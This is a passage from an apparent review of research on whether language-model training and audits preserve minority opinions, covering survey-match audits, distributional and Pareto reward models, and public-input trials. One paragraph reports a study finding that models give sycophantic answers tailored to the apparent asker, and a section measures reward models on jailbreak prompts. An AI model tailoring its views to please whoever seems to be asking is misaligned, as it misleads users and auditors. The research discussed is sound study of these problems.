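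In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026) instead compared the probabilities that models assign to each answer with Pew survey results from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o mini's match fell from 95.2% on non-religious questions to 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 94.6% to 89.9%. They conclude that models do worst on religion, but GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on questions about demographic subjects such as age and income (88.8%), and Gemini did about as badly on a mixed group of other questions (89.5%).

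In a test of Indian religious identities, GPT-4o mini tended to rate negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones. It tended to do the reverse for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians. The test measures stereotypes about groups, so a model could pass it and still leave out what members of those groups believe.

In the same study, Llama 3.2 scored 0.95 on the opinion-match score for Taiwan, a close match, but 0.88 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 1 is the worst possible result. The two results could conflict this much on the same questions only if each question had well over a dozen possible answers. The opinion-match score probably covers the non-religious questions, and the Jensen–Shannon result the religious ones.

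### Individuals inside the averages

In the most detailed recent audit, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times, took each model's most common answer, and measured its distance from the answer of each of 50,116 people in 30 countries.

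The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. They were further from religious people, and Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group in the study. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051, an average difference of about a quarter of a step on a five-point question. Sweden and Bulgaria, the best- and worst-matched countries, were 0.090 apart. Reweighting respondents to give every country a similar social make-up barely reduced the differences between countries.

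These gaps are small next to the differences between models, whose overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745. But a high score doesn't always mean broad representation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and Mistral Large second highest, and both often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's opinion, even if hardly anyone holds it.

Scoring individuals makes dissent easier to find. If a city model usually answers A, this method gives supporters of A a score of 1, supporters of B 0.67 and supporters of C 0.33. An auditor can then identify the ten people furthest from the model, even if they come from every age group and party. Wightman and colleagues also checked how well country and 15 social characteristics together could predict a person's score. Their best predictions explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model, so the categories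 that audits usually report left most of the difference between well-matched and badly matched people unexplained.

The method also hides variation in the model's answers. If a model answered A in 18 conversations and C in two, recording only its most common answer would omit the two C answers. Wightman and colleagues ran a second analysis that allowed for this variation and found similar patterns across groups, which makes their group comparisons more credible. However, that analysis doesn't show how often any given minority answer appeared.

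Refusals are a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about a fifth of the time. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the questions where a dissenter would most want to know how a model responds.

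A model may also give different answers to different people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which tested six models on 500 Pew questions, argues that political audits reflect models' tendency to give answers that would please the kind of person who seems to be asking. If so, an audit describes how a model answers an apparent researcher, and a resident who opposes car-free streets might get different answers.

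### Does post-training narrow the range of views?

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chatbot through post-training, usually including RLHF. Preference collapse should make less common views rarer during post-training, and several audits have tested this by comparing models before and after it.

Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually makes language models' answers less similar to people's. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' answers and those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, where a lower distance means a closer match. For Americans, post-training raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The models' answers also became more concentrated on a few options.

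The size of the change varied a lot. The original LLaMA model had a distance of 0.38 from American opinion, compared with 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu, two tuned versions of it. GPT-3's distance from American and Japanese opinion barely rose, but its distance from German opinion rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Its answers to a personality questionnaire became closer to people's. However, Sorensen and colleagues weren't sure that one of the two GPT-3 models they compared was a post-trained version of the other. The effect clearly depends on the details of post-training, so it is too simple to say that post-training always narrows opinion.

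Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, object that a narrower range across replies need not mean fewer views. They put 434 questions on controversial topics to versions of Llama 2 and drew five replies to each. The base model's replies averaged 37 words and mostly answered yes or no. The chatbot's replies averaged 412 words, resembled one another more closely, and presented both sides much more often. On a smaller set of open-ended questions, material that a base model included but the chatbot left out was usually unhelpful.

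A multiple-choice survey can't detect this change. A model that would normally explain the cases for A, B and C has to pick one of them, and if it always picks A, the audit counts B and C as lost. Lake and colleagues are surely right that this can make post-training look worse than it is. They agree with Sorensen and colleagues that replies become more alike, and disagree mostly about what to conclude from that.

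However, their evidence is weaker for rare views. A reply that covers both sides of a yes-or-no question may still leave out a third position, and five replies are too few to find many minority views. If a base model argued for such a position in a tenth of its replies, all five would omit it 59% of the time, and the comparison could not show whether the chatbot had dropped it. GPT-4 also judged which missing material was helpful. It had gone through post-training, so it might undervalue the same things that post-training removes.

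In the most recent comparison, *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between emulating people, where a model answers many times as an individual and the researcher counts the answers, and estimating their opinions, where the model states what share of people would choose each answer. They tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics, for the whole US sample and six groups within it. For emulation, the models gave interview answers in their own words, and another language model sorted these into the survey's four options.

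The table gives the average total variation, so lower is better. Giving each option 25% would score 0.271.

| Model | Estimating | Emulating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |

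Post-training made all three models much worse at emulation and two of them better at estimation. In each case, it widened the knowledge-to-simulation gap that Meister and colleagues had described. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimation, had the best score on that task, 0.142.

Base models weren't very good at emulation either. They beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, which suggests that their errors usually landed on a neighbouring answer. Such errors may matter less to a pollster, but they still misrepresent supporters of C if the model counts them as supporters of B.

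Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Within each group, the post-trained models' answers were highly repetitive, even at a setting that encourages variety. A post-trained model asked to play Republicans and Democrats may make the parties look further apart than they are and leave out people who disagree with their own party. Text-davinci-003 had much the same problem in 2023.

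Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training creates a single assistant character, which then has to imitate everyone else, but they note that a general loss of variety could also explain the results. The study is small, and the model that sorted the answers agreed only moderately with a human expert (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

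This is good evidence that post-training still narrows the range across replies. It does not refute Lake and colleagues' main point, because each interview answer had to go into one of four categories, and a model playing a single survey respondent has no reason to set out several views. We still don't know whether a chatbot's long replies include positions as rare as C.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

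An audit can show whose answers a finished model is close to, but it can't show on its own why the model is closer to some people than to others. Suppose an auditor finds that the city's reward model gives C a 5% share. The theory predicts this figure when scores are fitted to the hundred residents' choices, but it might also result from a panel of annotators with too few drivers, or from a base model that already favoured car-free streets.

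Causes can also cancel each other out. If the base model favoured C, it might push the share back up to 10%, and the audit would show a perfect match even though the ten residents' judgments had lost half their weight in the fit.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) documents the base model's influence in two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the base models themselves. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable.

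Single words are very different from opinions about policy, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the gap in Elle's audit came from base models. But it does mean we can't assume that a reward model's values came only from its annotators, or attribute every gap to how it combined their choices.

The annotators are also a plausible cause. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched groups that resembled the crowdworkers in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and well educated, with almost nobody over 65. They declined to conclude that the crowdworkers were responsible, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models weren't public. AI21's feedback-trained model still matched much the same groups as the base models.

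Comparing a model before and after post-training holds the base model fixed, which narrows the possible causes of any change. But post-training changes several things at once, including who gives feedback, how the developer combines it, how strongly training optimizes for high scores, and what the developer tells the model to refuse. To isolate the effect of aggregation, a researcher would have to keep the base model, annotators and training settings the same and change only the rule that combines the judgments.

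The audits described here covered commercial chatbots, open language models and ordinary reward models, but no model guided by a moral graph. They therefore provide no evidence about whether a moral graph would leave a model closer to people with minority views. An audit comparing models trained with and without a moral graph would need to start both from the same base model. Otherwise, a difference between the base models, like the one between "Love" and "Freedom", could be mistaken for an effect of the graph.

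## Training experiments that try to keep disagreement

Training experiments can isolate causes that audits can't, because researchers choose what to change. Several teams have tried to keep disagreement when training models, by changing either what the reward model outputs or how the language model learns.

### A spread of scores for each reply

A reward model can give the same middling score to a reply that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to tell these apart. Their model assigns a probability to each possible score for a reply. The spread of scores is meant to reflect hidden context, such as who is judging, rather than a shortage of data, so collecting more data shouldn't make it disappear.

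The method has two forms. The mean-and-variance form gives each reply $a$ a bell curve with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. When a person picks $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread on either reply pulls the predicted vote towards 50–50. The categorical form uses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and gives each a probability $p(u_i \mid a)$. Its loss is

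$$-\log \sum_{i,j} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. This form can represent two opposed camps as two separate peaks, which a single bell curve cannot.

A summary measure, $r^2$, gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between replies:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

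A value of 1 would mean that hidden context makes no difference, and lower values mean that it matters more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic had collected. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained separate models on each half and on the two halves combined. The training data did not include which instruction the annotator had followed for each pair.

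| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance form | $r^2$, categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in both columns is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict that nobody labelled. A developer needs a comparison to interpret the absolute numbers, because a value of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one form and single-aim data in the other. A low value also doesn't identify the cause, since either careless annotators or a group with different values could produce it. This experiment mixed two instructions in equal amounts, which is an easier case than finding ten dissenters among a hundred people.

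The city shows why a spread can be hard to pin down. The residents prefer broad expansion (A) to exemptions (B) by 70 to 30, and prefer both to current access (C) by 90 to 10. Two very different bell-curve models reproduce these votes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: mean (standard deviation) | 1.83 (1.00) | 1.30 (0) | 0 (1.02) |
| Second model: mean (standard deviation) | 1.28 (1.00) | 0.69 (0.54) | 0 (0) |

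C is the most divisive answer in the first model, but everyone agrees about it in the second. The votes alone don't show which model is right, because three vote shares are too few to determine all the means and spreads. With five or more answers, there are more shares than unknowns, so this ambiguity shrinks, but the result still depends on assuming that opinions follow bell curves.

### Acting on the spread

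A developer can use the spread by ranking replies by a low percentile of their scores instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

Recording disagreement improved safety only when the decision rule also changed. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did worse when replies were ranked by average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking by the 1st percentile instead lowered the rates to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the categorical model. Both were about 66% accurate at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

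In the city, the same rule, applied to a correct spread, would select B, because ten residents rank A last, 90 rank C last and nobody ranks B last. The ten dissenters would therefore change the outcome, although C would still never appear. The rule gives any group larger than 1% something like a veto, whatever its reasons for objecting.

$r^2$ partly addresses the first of the four tests of survival, because it shows that some disagreement is recorded but not which views are. The jailbreak result is relevant to the fourth, effect, but it covers only the reward model's ranking, not the effect on a trained chatbot. Neither measures proportions or reasons.

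### Predicted spread and actual disagreement

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, directly compared the spread of a model's predicted ratings with disagreement between people. They studied ordinary language models acting as judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. Such a judge gives a probability to every possible rating, so the researchers could measure its spread without special training.

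Across 961 comparisons that several people had judged, the spread of the model's judgment correlated weakly with the spread of the human judgments in ten of 12 settings, at between 0.14 and 0.27, and not at all in the other two. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in rank. On a second dataset, in which people rated replies for five qualities, the correlation was weak to moderate for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but absent for complexity and verbosity. A third dataset showed no correlation, and the model judges' distributions matched people's less well than a single fixed answer did.

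The format of the judgment also affected the spread. Asking GPT-4o to explain itself before rating a single reply cut its average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 99-point scale, multiples of five got far more probability than their neighbours. These peaks only reflect a bias toward round numbers, but someone looking for opposed camps could easily mistake them for disagreement.

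Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to predict a distribution, so their results don't refute distributional preference learning. But they show that a spread needs checking against repeated human judgments before treating it as a measure of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the spread in their own models against the labelling instructions, not against annotators who disagreed.

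### Keeping track of who disagrees

Even an accurate spread for every reply doesn't show whether the same people keep losing. For example, a city might adopt two measures, each of which half the residents value at 1 and the other half at 0. Each measure has the same spread whether the same half benefits from both, leaving everyone else with nothing, or a different half benefits from each, so that everyone gains something.

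In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) cite this problem as a reason to keep a set of complete reward functions, each of which could belong to a real group. They accept that separate spreads are enough when each choice stands alone, as in much chatbot training. But we still can't use the spreads to identify a person who is outvoted on one prompt after another.

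Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL) treats every recorded comparison as a separate goal. It looks for candidates that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate satisfies the same comparisons plus at least one more. The search starts with a pool of random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. It discards the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and continues until one is left. It skips any comparison that all the remaining candidates get wrong. The survivor goes into a new pool, and the process repeats with a fresh order until the new pool is full. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the candidates and begins again.

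Because the comparisons come in random order, a rare one sometimes comes first and eliminates every candidate reward function that suits the majority. A minority's reward function can therefore survive without anyone labelling the minority.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if people make no mistakes, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best one for any group, so the pool may also contain candidates that suit nobody. Suppose the city's pool starts with all six rankings and each resident has judged all three pairs. A single selection then picks a ranking with A first about 66% of the time, B first 30% and C first 4%. The ten residents' ranking (C, B, A) accounts for only 1.2 points of that 4%. The other 2.8 points come from C, A, B, which no resident holds.

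This happens because the comparisons aren't linked to the people who made them. The city where nobody puts C first has the same pooled comparisons, so the method would produce the same candidates there. A candidate that favours C is therefore not evidence that anyone does. When the system chooses a candidate for a particular user, it does have linked answers, because it can check which candidate fits that user's own choices. In one of the experiments, the researchers chose a candidate using comparisons from a single group, in a set 2% the size of the training data.

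That experiment had two equal groups who agreed about some options and disagreed sharply about others. POPL recovered a suitable reward function for each group, while the baseline, a Bayesian method that assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, recovered only one. In a small grid world where the groups preferred different doors, POPL produced a policy for each group, while a rival method served one. In simulated robot tasks where one group wanted speed and the other wanted gentle movement, POPL's policies served both groups better than the baselines did and included better compromises.

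The researchers then used the same helpfulness and harmlessness data as Siththaranjan and colleagues. The table shows how often each method scored the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt higher than the harmless one. The cautious score is the 1st percentile for distributional models and the 10th for the other two.

| Method, trained on mixed data | Average score | Cautious score | Helpfulness accuracy, average and cautious |
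|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | n/a | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4%, 66.4% |
| Distributional, categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2%, 66.2% |
| Bayesian baseline | 28.3% | 27.8% | 67.5%, 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1%, 65.7% |

POPL was the only alternative that beat the ordinary reward model without using a cautious rule, although the categorical model did slightly better when it used one. POPL also took less work, because the researchers adjusted only the last layer of an existing reward model.

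Recovering a reward function for each group addresses the first test, whether a view is on record, and the jailbreak rates again address whether it has an effect. The experiments don't test whether the pool holds views in the right proportions. They also provide little evidence about small minorities, because the synthetic groups were equal in size and the language data was split evenly between its two aims.

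### Matching the reward model's shares

These methods change how a model scores replies, but preference collapse happens in the training that follows. Xiao and colleagues tried to prevent it by replacing the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. They looked for a term $R(\pi)$, depending only on a reply's probability $\pi$, that would make the language model's shares equal the reward model's:

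$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+R(\pi(y))\big]$$

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This means that $r(y)+\frac{d}{d\pi}[\pi R(\pi)]$ has the same value for every reply. If the shares match the reward model, then $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

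and $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$ solves this equation. On average the new term is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. The training therefore balances high scores against variety.

The reference model doesn't appear in this objective, so its biases no longer affect the target. It would be simpler to stop training early or to replace the usual penalty with another from the same general family, but stopping early leaves the biased target in place, and Xiao and colleagues show that changing the penalty in this way doesn't remove the bias either.

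The formula gives some probability to every possible string of words, and most strings are nonsense. The researchers therefore trained a version that applies only to replies that resemble natural language.

They compared it with standard RLHF on two small open models and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and its reward model. The divergence fell by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68) and by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57), but neither model came close to fully matching its reward model.

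This tests proportion against the reward model, not against the people behind it. The objective also puts little weight on rare views. A city model that always answers A falls 0.45 short of the best possible value, while one that balances A and B correctly but never mentions C falls only 0.05 short. Most of the gain from matching therefore comes before C reappears, so a lower divergence doesn't show that any rare view has returned. Checking that would require sorting the replies by viewpoint and counting them.

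### Rewarding several views in one reply

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model to put several views in the same reply, even when the user hasn't asked for them. They do this instead of matching shares across many replies.

The researchers started from ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs everyday situations with relevant values, rights and duties, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing near-duplicates and adding views where there were too few, they had 30,781 situations, each with at least five distinct views. They first trained small models to list perspectives and then summarise them. Next, a model wrote several replies to each prompt, and training made replies more likely if their reward was above the group's average.

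The reward had three parts. Coverage, worth up to 1.5, was the share of the reference views that the reply contained. Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, was the share of the reply's listed perspectives that didn't repeat one another. Correct formatting was worth up to 0.2. A similarity model matched perspectives with reference views one to one, so a single vague sentence couldn't count as several views.

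Removing either safeguard made the replies worse. Without the one-to-one matching, a separate measure of coverage fell from 54.6 to 39.4 on situations with five reference views. Coverage barely changed without the uniqueness reward, but the replies kept getting longer and more repetitive. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage cut coverage to 43.7.

On the same measure, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.0 when asked an ordinary question, 27.3 when told to include several views, and 47.2 after training. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 39.2 when told to include several views. An older system that combines several specialised models also scored 39.2.

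The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the first measure but scored slightly lower (0.428 to 0.441) on an adapted version of OvertonBench, a separate benchmark of how well replies represent different views. It still did much better there than the untrained version with an explicit prompt (0.337). Some of the large gain on the first measure probably came from learning how the reference views are worded, but the gain over the untrained version on OvertonBench suggests that the model also learned something more general.

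This reward protects rare views unusually well, provided they are on the list. If the city's reference list contains A, B and C, leaving out C reduces the reward as much as leaving out A. The reward therefore depends on whether views appear, regardless of their proportions. It also encourages the model to explain each view, although the explanations may not be the ones the view's supporters would give.

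The weak point is the list of views. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups, so a city that used such data without consulting its residents could get a reply that covers every listed view and still leaves out C. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a reply cover more views, but it doesn't show that the added views came from people who held them.

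### Whether a graph helps by itself

Moral graphs store more structure than a list of scores, so the graph format may have benefits of its own. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train language models on graphs using GraphDPO. GraphDPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The graph links replies to the same prompt, with arrows from better replies to worse ones. Replies that are tied or can't be compared share a layer and have no arrow between them. If $s_i$ measures how much training has raised the probability of reply $i$ relative to the reference model, the loss for that reply is

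$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}}$$

Training pushes each reply above all those in lower layers but doesn't order replies within the same layer. An ordinary ranking would have to put tied replies in an arbitrary order, and the model would learn from that order.

With eight replies per prompt, GraphDPO answered 92.4% of school maths problems correctly, compared with 87.1% for ordinary DPO. It also did better on harder maths (87.4% against 82.7%) and programming (72.9% against 68.4%). Every answer to the school problems was either right or wrong, so the graph had only two layers. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain there to how the loss groups comparisons and ignores ties, rather than to a deeper graph. The programming graphs could have more layers because programs can pass different fractions of the tests.

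None of the three experiments measured whether minority views survive. Correctness was determined by checking answers or running programs, and the paper leaves noisy human preferences to future work. Its graph also connects replies, whereas a moral graph connects values that people have described and compared.

Before such a method could use the city residents' judgments, the developer would have to reduce each split to a single arrow or a tie. The graph can't contain loops, so it can't have one arrow for the 70 residents who prefer A to B and an opposite arrow for the other 30. If the majority decides each arrow, A goes above B, B goes above C, and training makes C less likely. If the developer treats the 70–30 split as a tie, A and B share the top layer, but C stays at the bottom. Moving C out of the bottom layer would require treating the 90–10 splits as ties too, which would leave no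 arrows and nothing for the model to learn.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain arrows a weight between 0 and 1, which could reduce the majority's influence, but they haven't tested this. Their results show that it helps to leave tied replies unranked against each other. When people disagree, though, the method still depends on an earlier decision about which disagreements count as ties.

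### A separate model for each person

Another response is to personalize models to individual users rather than look for one model that suits everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the combined preferences produces a direct model, which suits the 40% poorly. The paper argues that averaged preferences can describe a user who doesn't exist.

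Personalisation could serve the 40% without making anything worse for the 60%. A system can store a short summary of each user's preferences, train a small add-on for each user, or put their past conversations in the prompt. The paper reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. It notes that such systems could trap people in their existing opinions or manipulate them, and proposes keeping some safety rules the same for everyone.

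This argument is strong for tone, length and level of detail, where one person's choice has little effect on other people. POPL could serve the same purpose, since it keeps several reward functions and selects one for each user. But personalisation can't settle decisions people have to share, such as the city's street plan.

A system can also predict individuals well without representing a population's disagreement. A system that predicts A for all hundred residents gets 70 first choices right but erases both minority views. A system that has the exact shares but no information about individuals could draw its predictions at random in the proportions 70, 20 and 10. It would get only 54 right on average, although its answers would represent the city far better.

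Better personalisation narrows this gap but may not close it. A system could predict the views of 90 residents correctly and be wrong about all 10 who favour C. Correct predictions for every resident would add up to the correct shares, but high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Reporting accuracy separately for the residents who favour C would show whether their view has survived.

The problem returns with new users because, until a system has learned something about them, it has to give them a default answer based on other people's combined preferences.

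## Participant trials of moral graphs and public constitutions

The training experiments used existing data or invented groups, so they couldn't show what people think of a process that is supposed to represent them. In 2023, two projects collected views from the American public specifically to guide a chatbot. The Meaning Alignment Institute built its first moral graph with 500 people. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 people to write and vote on rules.

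### The 500-person trial

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one was about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. Participants then completed an interview, approved a values card and judged three stories. These steps took a median of 15 minutes.

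Of the 500 participants, 97% ended the interview with a card. The finished graph had 85 distinct cards, 100 arrows and one small loop. About 4% of the conflicts between values stayed unresolved.

The trial did well at recording rare values. If each participant contributed one card, at most 20 cards could have had 25 or more authors, so a rule requiring 5% support would have removed at least 65 of the 85. Merging seems to have upset few people, since 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

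The 4% figure is weaker evidence of agreement. The language model paired cards only if one could plausibly improve on the other, so participants may never have judged the pairs most likely to divide them. The figure also leaves out any disagreement about the arrows that did form, since an arrow didn't require a unanimous vote.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report emphasised agreement between Republicans and Democrats. The institute searched the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but both judged the same third value to be wiser, and it found some. That is encouraging, but the report doesn't say how common these cases were. Agreement between two large parties also reveals little about a view held by one person in ten.

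Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to apply to the question they had picked. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply beyond the situations they came from. But contexts are supposed to protect minority values, and a minority value is safest when people recognise that it suits one situation better than another. These participants made no such distinction between the questions, though the test may have hidden some differences because the system mostly displayed cards similar to the participant's own.

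### The case of "Informed Autonomy"

The strongest evidence that a small group's value can win comes from the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether the graph could identify expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, so they treated personal experience of the decision as expertise. They used a language model to find the transcripts in which participants explicitly mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As described earlier, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes.

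It is less clear that "Informed Autonomy" was a minority value. Klingefjord and colleagues report how many of the 60 conversations produced it, but not how many other participants wrote the same card. Respect for a person's informed choice is a common idea in American arguments about abortion, so many other participants may have written the card too. That could have helped it, because participants judge stories close to their own card and so a popular card receives more judgments.

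The group of experts is also loosely defined. It leaves out anyone who had an abortion but didn't tell a chatbot about it. It probably includes the participant from the published abortion interview, who once expected to be pregnant and would have chosen an abortion at the time. That person's card, "Religious Adherence", lost to another card in its branch of the graph. The roughly 47 conversations that didn't produce "Informed Autonomy" produced 19 other values, and the paper doesn't report what happened to them. The top value was the most common one in a group that disagreed a good deal.

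GPT-4 may also have influenced the result, because it conducted the interviews and wrote the stories. If it is biased towards advice that respects autonomy, it could have steered participants towards the "Informed Autonomy" card and then written more convincing stories about people who adopted it. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the stories with real accounts of people whose values changed. A quicker check would be to repeat the process with a different model. If the card still rose, GPT-4's bias would be a much less likely explanation.

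According to the paper's abstract, expert values "often" rise to the top, but the paper charts only this one. To support "often", researchers would need to trace all 85 cards and check whether those with few authors rise more than expected by chance. They should also shuffle the order in which participants enter the calculation, because rankings based on only a few arrows can change a lot when one more is added.

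### What the 89% figures measure

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants in the trial felt well represented and that 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

The first figure mostly concerns the interview. The follow-up survey asked whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as agreement. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied, so a high score is unsurprising. A dissenter might feel that a card captures their view perfectly even if it loses every comparison.

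The fairness figure is more relevant to aggregation. Participants saw their own card next to two neighbours from the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. This is better than asking for a general opinion of the process, but participants saw only a tiny part of the graph. Seeing a card ranked below their own also probably made it easier to accept that another was ranked above it.

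The paper describes this result in three ways. According to the abstract, 89% thought the final graph was fair. According to the main text, 89% thought their own value's position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of the people whose value others had judged less wise endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix version is a much stronger claim, because people can accept that their value lost fairly without changing their minds. Since the appendix cites the main text as its source, the main text's wording is the safest to use.

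Even with that wording, the figure could hide the complete alienation of a small minority. Suppose 89 of the hundred residents in the imaginary city call the result fair. The 11 objectors could be a random mix that includes only about one of the ten people who want to keep current car access (C), or they could be all ten supporters of C and one other person.

Klingefjord and colleagues don't break down the remaining 11%, so the paper doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Some indirect evidence suggests that the unhappy participants weren't all on one political side. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first answer was, and the ratings didn't correlate with how well participants felt their values cards expressed what they cared about. The Institute also found that Republicans endorsed their cards more strongly than Democrats did. But both results concern people's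 own cards. It would be more useful to compare the fairness ratings of people whose card won with those of people whose card lost, and to compare cards with one author to cards with many.

These are also all opinions about the process, which participants gave just after taking part. Nobody had used a chatbot trained on the graph. The Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike. A harder test would be to have people judge the final output, as studies of AI-written group summaries do.

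### Majority rule or agreement across groups

The other project produced a constitution, a list of principles for a chatbot to follow. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer then trains the chatbot on those choices. Anthropic's staff had written the company's existing constitution, and the project tested whether the public could write one instead.

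For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier pilots without this filter had attracted off-topic submissions. The filter was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it excluded people who had paid little attention to AI, whose views may well differ.

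Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful material and anything they considered irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements.

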